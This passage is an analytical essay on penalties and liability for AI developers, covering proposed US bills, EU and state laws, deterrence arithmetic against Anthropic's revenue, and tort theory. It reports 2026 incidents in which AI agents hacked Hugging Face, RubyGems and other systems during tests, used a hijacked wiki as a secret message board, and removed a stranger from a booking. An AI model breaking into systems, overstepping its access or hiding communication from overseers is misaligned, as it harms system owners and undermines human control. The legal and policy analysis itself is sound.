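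Members of Congress have proposed further penalties. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, and could fine the developer $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would extend the federal law against hacking to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. MeriTalk reports that developers would face criminal and civil liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

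The harshest penalties are in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill proposed by Sanders and Casar. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. People who try to get around the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the corporate death penalty.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Heaviest penalty | Main purpose |
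|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law, in force | $1 million per violation | Deterrence |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Deterrence |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York) | Bill | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day for later violations | Deterrence |
| AI Act (EU) | Law, partly in force | For general-purpose models, 3% of turnover or €15 million | Deterrence |
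| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Bill, in a House committee | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Incapacitation, with fines to deter disobedience |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Bill | Prosecution and lawsuits under hacking law | Deterrence and retribution |
| CLAIM Act (US) | Draft bill | Damages set by courts | Compensation and deterrence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bill | 20 years in prison, or dissolution of a company | Deterrence and incapacitation |

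The federal bills may change a lot before any pass. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on the main ideas, and President Trump dislikes anything that could slow the industry. The proposed ban on superintelligence was unlikely to pass from the start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

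### Fines and revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has had to publish its accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the company's revenue for the three months to 30 September 2026 as $16.96 billion. That is about $184 million a day, or $128,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
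| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| RAISE Act 2.0, a later violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | 12 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of revenue in 2025 | $138 million | 18 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order for 30 days | $600 million | A little over 3 days |

The EU figure is low because Anthropic has grown so fast. Its revenue in 2025 was only $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. If its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 is the same as in the third, its total for the year will be about $50 billion, 3% of which is $1.5 billion.

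Revenue makes a company look richer than it is, though. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so a penalty of $20 million a day throughout the quarter would have more than quadrupled the loss. In any case, deterrence depends on what a developer gains by breaking the rule. Publishing a safety plan is cheap, so a threat of $1 million may well be enough to make a company do it. But suppose finishing a set of safety tests would delay a new model by a week, and the delay would cost Anthropic 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A company that skipped the tests and lied about it would come out ahead even if it were certain to pay a $1 million fine. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the fine would have to exceed $52 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average.

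Daily fines also preserve marginal deterrence. A developer that has missed a 72-hour reporting deadline owes the same fixed fine however late it reports, but under a daily fine it would save money by reporting on the tenth day instead of the twentieth.

These fines are all far smaller than a retributivist would think fitting for a disaster, because they mainly enforce duties that apply before one happens. The 20-year sentence is different, because a person who knowingly tries to build a machine that could overthrow humanity might deserve it whether or not the machine works. But the bill would also cover a system that someone could easily modify to reach human level. Engineers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, so prosecutors would have to show what the engineers expected.

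### The 2026 break-ins and what followed

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. It was the worst of several such incidents. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki to use as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and got into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other people's systems without permission during tests, and Google has revealed that its Gemini models hacked three companies in May.

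Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes an attack that forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to stop accepting new users in May. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. OpenAI attributes a break-in at Hugging Face to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning that the agents hacked as a shortcut.

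Agents have caused trouble for ordinary users too. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else.

The legal consequences have been mild so far. Nobody had brought criminal charges against OpenAI by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), although California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new White House task force warned developers to report incidents at once. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the task force did not specify what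 would happen to developers that failed to report.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that prosecutors face a problem because hacking law requires a human being who meant to break in, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Hawley and Murphy's bill would remove much of this problem. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might hack, since it was testing exactly that, so a trial would depend on whether it had contained them with reasonable care. The AI Kill Switch Act might not apply, because it covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

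Victims may have a better chance in civil court. Two years before the break-in, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought existing law would plausibly make the company liable for negligence, but warned that a final judgment can take years or even decades and that most such claims settle before judges clarify the law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful.

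Developers can also try to pass the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest developers has changed its terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. These terms could protect the developer from its customers' claims, but they cannot bind a stranger whose computers its AI has broken into.

Weil would award punitive damages for near misses like these, but these incidents also show that a state can receive several warnings in a few months without punishing anyone. If developers conclude that break-ins lead only to an apology and some lawyers' fees, increasing the penalties the law allows will have little effect.

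### A penalty for people who would die anyway

If advanced AI killed everyone, it would kill its developers too. Some critics of liability therefore doubt that a penalty could add any deterrence, because a fine won't deter anyone who is willing to risk death.

Weil replies that developers feel only their own loss. At $10 million per life, a 1% chance of human extinction costs eight billion people a total of $800 trillion, but it costs the chief executive of an AI company only $100,000. Even if he values his own life a thousand times as highly as regulators do, the risk costs him $100 million. Suppose he owns 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly what some investors thought Anthropic was worth, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). A decision that raised the company's value by 1% would earn him $150 million, so on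 these figures he would take the risk.

Most executives have children and friends they care about, and few are this calculating. But Weil is right that their fear of dying gives them only a tiny fraction of the reason for caution that the rest of the world has. A developer's own survival could even be a reason to hurry, if he thinks AI will cure diseases that would otherwise kill him.

Weil's reply explains why developers take too little care, but a threat of punishment can affect them only if it applies to a smaller disaster or to conduct before a disaster. An executive who accepts a 1% chance that everyone dies may still refuse a 50% chance of a year in prison for signing a false safety report. This is a good reason to support the officer's certification in RAISE Act 2.0, provided that legislators attach a personal penalty to lying in it. Penalties can also apply to smaller disasters, since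 an AI system could kill thousands of people or shut down hospitals and leave its developers alive to be prosecuted.

### Developers who expect no disaster

No penalty for causing a disaster will deter a developer who is certain that no disaster will happen, but many developers are not certain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly", according to AP. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has warned of "civilization destruction".

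These statements support the case for deterrence less than they seem to, because someone can expect AI to cause a disaster without expecting to cause it himself. Amodei's estimate was about AI in general. An executive who thinks his rivals are more careless may believe that each month he stays ahead of them makes the world safer. A heavier penalty for causing a catastrophe would not change his plans, since he expects someone else to face it.

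As with the missing safety valve, the best response is to punish an executive for things he knows he is doing, such as leaving a test unfinished or giving a test environment a route to the internet. Even an executive who is sure that his model will not escape knows whether he has tested it.

Sincere confidence also affects what a developer deserves. A person who publicly puts the danger at 25% and carries on is easier to convict of knowingly taking a serious risk than one who honestly thinks it is zero. That gives executives a reason to keep quiet about their worries, which would be bad because legislators and the public have learned a lot about the danger from executives' public remarks.

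### Rivals who would go ahead

Deterring one company, like incapacitating it, may achieve little if others do the work instead. Suppose a threatened fine persuades the most cautious of five developers to spend six months on extra tests. The other four may overtake it in that time, and a less cautious company will then have the world's most powerful AI system.

This objection is strong against penalties that fall on only some developers, but a penalty that applies to all of them can help a company that wants to be careful. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* recalls earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause work if their safety measures proved inadequate. A company that keeps such a promise alone may lose its customers to one that breaks it. If all of them face the same penalty for continuing,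 each has less reason to fear that stopping will ruin it. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight. Some of this may be public relations, but it is also what one would expect from people who each want the others to slow down.

Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. Opponents of the ban on superintelligence argue that China would continue developing it while American companies stopped. Sanders told the Associated Press that the two countries would have to cooperate, and compared this to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. A treaty could work if it let each country check what the other was doing, but no such treaty exists.

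A state can reach some foreign developers through its own laws. New York's law applies to models that operate in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. A Chinese company that wants American or European customers therefore has something to lose. That threat would not deter a laboratory that planned to use its system only internally, or one that worked for an army.

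The objection also matters much less for some rules than for others. A country that paused all advanced development for a year would lose much of its lead. Requiring developers to disconnect a hacking test from the internet would burden them very little and would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Developers beyond the reach of courts

A developer that built a superintelligent system and kept control of it might become more powerful than any government. Courts could then punish only the developers that failed, so a developer might even see success as its best protection against punishment. Many of the developers that failed would already be bankrupt, so the threat of a later trial would add little deterrence whether a developer succeeded or failed.

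Penalties for attempting to build such a system avoid this problem, because prosecutors can bring charges while the state is still stronger than the company. They would first need to find the project, which should not be difficult at present. Anthropic, for example, has about 5,300 employees and has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. A company that large depends on lenders, chip suppliers and electricity companies, and courts can punish all of them for helping an illegal project. Most of these businesses would presumably refuse to take part long before anyone was imprisoned.

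If researchers discover how to train powerful systems with much less computing power, a smaller group could train one unnoticed. The 20-year sentence would then have to deter people who thought they would probably never be caught, and research on ordinary crime suggests that long sentences are poor at deterring such people.

### Liability and the search for danger

Heavy liability can discourage any company from investigating itself. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this is especially worrying with AI, because most of the people who could discover the dangers work for the developers. A developer's own reports may help a victim prove both that it knew of a risk and that its model caused the harm. Makers of toxic chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to run tests.

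Liability can even encourage a company to release a model in a more dangerous way. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can record what each customer does with it. If it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run a copy and the developer will have no record. This would make it easier for a criminal to use the model to attack a hospital, but the victims would have little evidence of which model he had used and would be less likely to win a lawsuit against the developer.

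One reply is that a developer with a good record of testing has a better defence against a negligence suit. When a family sued OpenAI after their son's suicide, the company argued in court that it had tested its models thoroughly. Ramakrishnan accepts that this gives developers some incentive to investigate, which is partly why he prefers negligence to the strict liability that Weil favours.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that negligence liability works better when a company cannot pay for the harm, as Shavell found. In one of his examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage if it takes no precautions. It can choose between three safety programmes.

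| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus the developer's own expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

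The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. If courts applied a negligence rule and accepted the advanced programme as careful, the developer would adopt it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the basic programme at $60 million. This result supports Ramakrishnan. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Under a negligence rule, it would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $30 billion to lose.

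The largest developers now have much more than that to lose, at least on paper, so either rule would give them enough reason to be careful about a disaster of this size. For the larger disasters that worry Weil, even $1.5 trillion would not be enough. Much of that value also reflects guesses about future profits, and it could disappear before the victims collected anything.

Ramakrishnan describes a further danger in the period after a company has caused a disaster but before a court has ruled on it. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could rush out a new system that has a 5% chance of earning $100 billion and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company everything. It would normally refuse, because the expected gain is $5 billion and the expected loss is $10 billion. But if it already faces claims of $150 billion for an earlier disaster, it will lose everything if it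 does nothing, and the new system gives it a 5% chance of paying the claims and keeping $50 billion. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. An agency with the power to stop the company's work at once, as the AI Kill Switch Act proposes, could prevent the gamble, whereas a larger claim for damages would only make it more tempting.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to discourage developers from staying ignorant of the harms their models cause. Legislators could award extra damages against a developer that failed to discover and disclose a harm its model had caused, or that had not hired independent experts to look for such harms. After a catastrophe, they could make its directors personally liable for not hiring those experts. They could also penalise a developer that omitted a precaution a comparable company was using. These proposals follow the same logic as giving companies credit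 for reporting their own crimes, but they depend on a victim winning a lawsuit, so a developer that hid the harm well enough might escape these penalties too.

He doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks, with independent people checking that they do. He has become more pessimistic about relying on lawsuits. In 2024 he argued that it might be too early for detailed regulation because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now thinks they are appearing.

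I find this persuasive about investigation, but it is a weaker objection to penalties in general than it sounds. Without a penalty, a developer could ignore a duty to test. At the Senate hearing, Hawley predicted that liable companies would pay "a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Chris Painter, whose organisation METR evaluates AI models, asked instead for more public disclosure, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Hawley's proposal could make that disclosure harder to achieve if it punished companies for what they found, but would make it easier if the heaviest penalties were for hiding those findings.

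### Trials after a disaster

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, has predicted that there will be trials if AI causes a disaster. Survivors of a great disaster usually want someone to blame, and AI executives are famous and have talked publicly about the danger.

Such trials might not need any new law. Killing people through recklessness is already a crime, and so is lying to investors about a product's safety. The main difficulty for prosecutors would be proving what each person knew. But angry survivors might want to punish people simply for building advanced AI, even though it was legal at the time.

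Most legal systems forbid punishing people for acts that were not crimes when committed, under the principle of no crime without prior law, or *nullum crimen sine lege*. The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing criminal laws that apply to earlier acts. The principle gives people fair warning and prevents those in power from criminalizing what their enemies have already done.

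The Allies tested the rule against retroactive punishment at Nuremberg, where they charged German leaders with waging aggressive war. The defendants objected that waging such a war had not been a crime for individuals when they did it. The judges answered that the rule was a principle of justice, and that men who attacked their neighbours in breach of treaties must have known they were doing wrong, so it would be more unjust to let them go than to punish them.

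A retributivist can believe that some acts deserve punishment before any legislature has named them. That view would fit a developer who hid evidence that his system was about to kill people. It is much harder to apply to an engineer who worked openly in an industry that governments were encouraging, and who thought, as many experts did, that the risk was worth taking. The retributivist would still have to show that the engineer knew his work was wrong.

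Retroactive trials can deter only developers who expect them. Elmore's prediction of such trials might itself make some developers more careful. The Afghan warlord Dostum similarly warned his commanders about a court that had never tried anyone. But developers cannot learn from the prediction which precautions would keep them out of prison. An executive who expects a furious jury whatever he does has some reason to prevent a disaster, and also a reason to destroy any record of his doubts.

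Civil liability can be applied retroactively more easily than criminal penalties, because the constitutional ban concerns punishment. American courts have let the government use the Superfund law to make companies pay for cleaning up waste they dumped legally before the law existed. Legislators could similarly make AI developers pay for some past harms, but this would mainly compensate victims, since it would come too late to deter the conduct that caused those harms.

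Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and he wants governments to enforce a ban on it. He rejects private violence against developers because it lacks the predictability of law. A statute tells people in advance what the state will use force to prevent, so a developer can avoid that force by stopping the forbidden work. Someone who attacks an AI researcher gives her no such choice and decides her guilt without a trial.

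Private violence would also fail to stop AI development, which is spread across dozens of laboratories in several countries, and would probably frighten companies into becoming more secretive. A law can apply to every developer in a country at once, and governments can extend it to other countries by treaty. Congress has not passed such a law and may never do so, but that does not make an attack on one researcher any more likely to stop the others.
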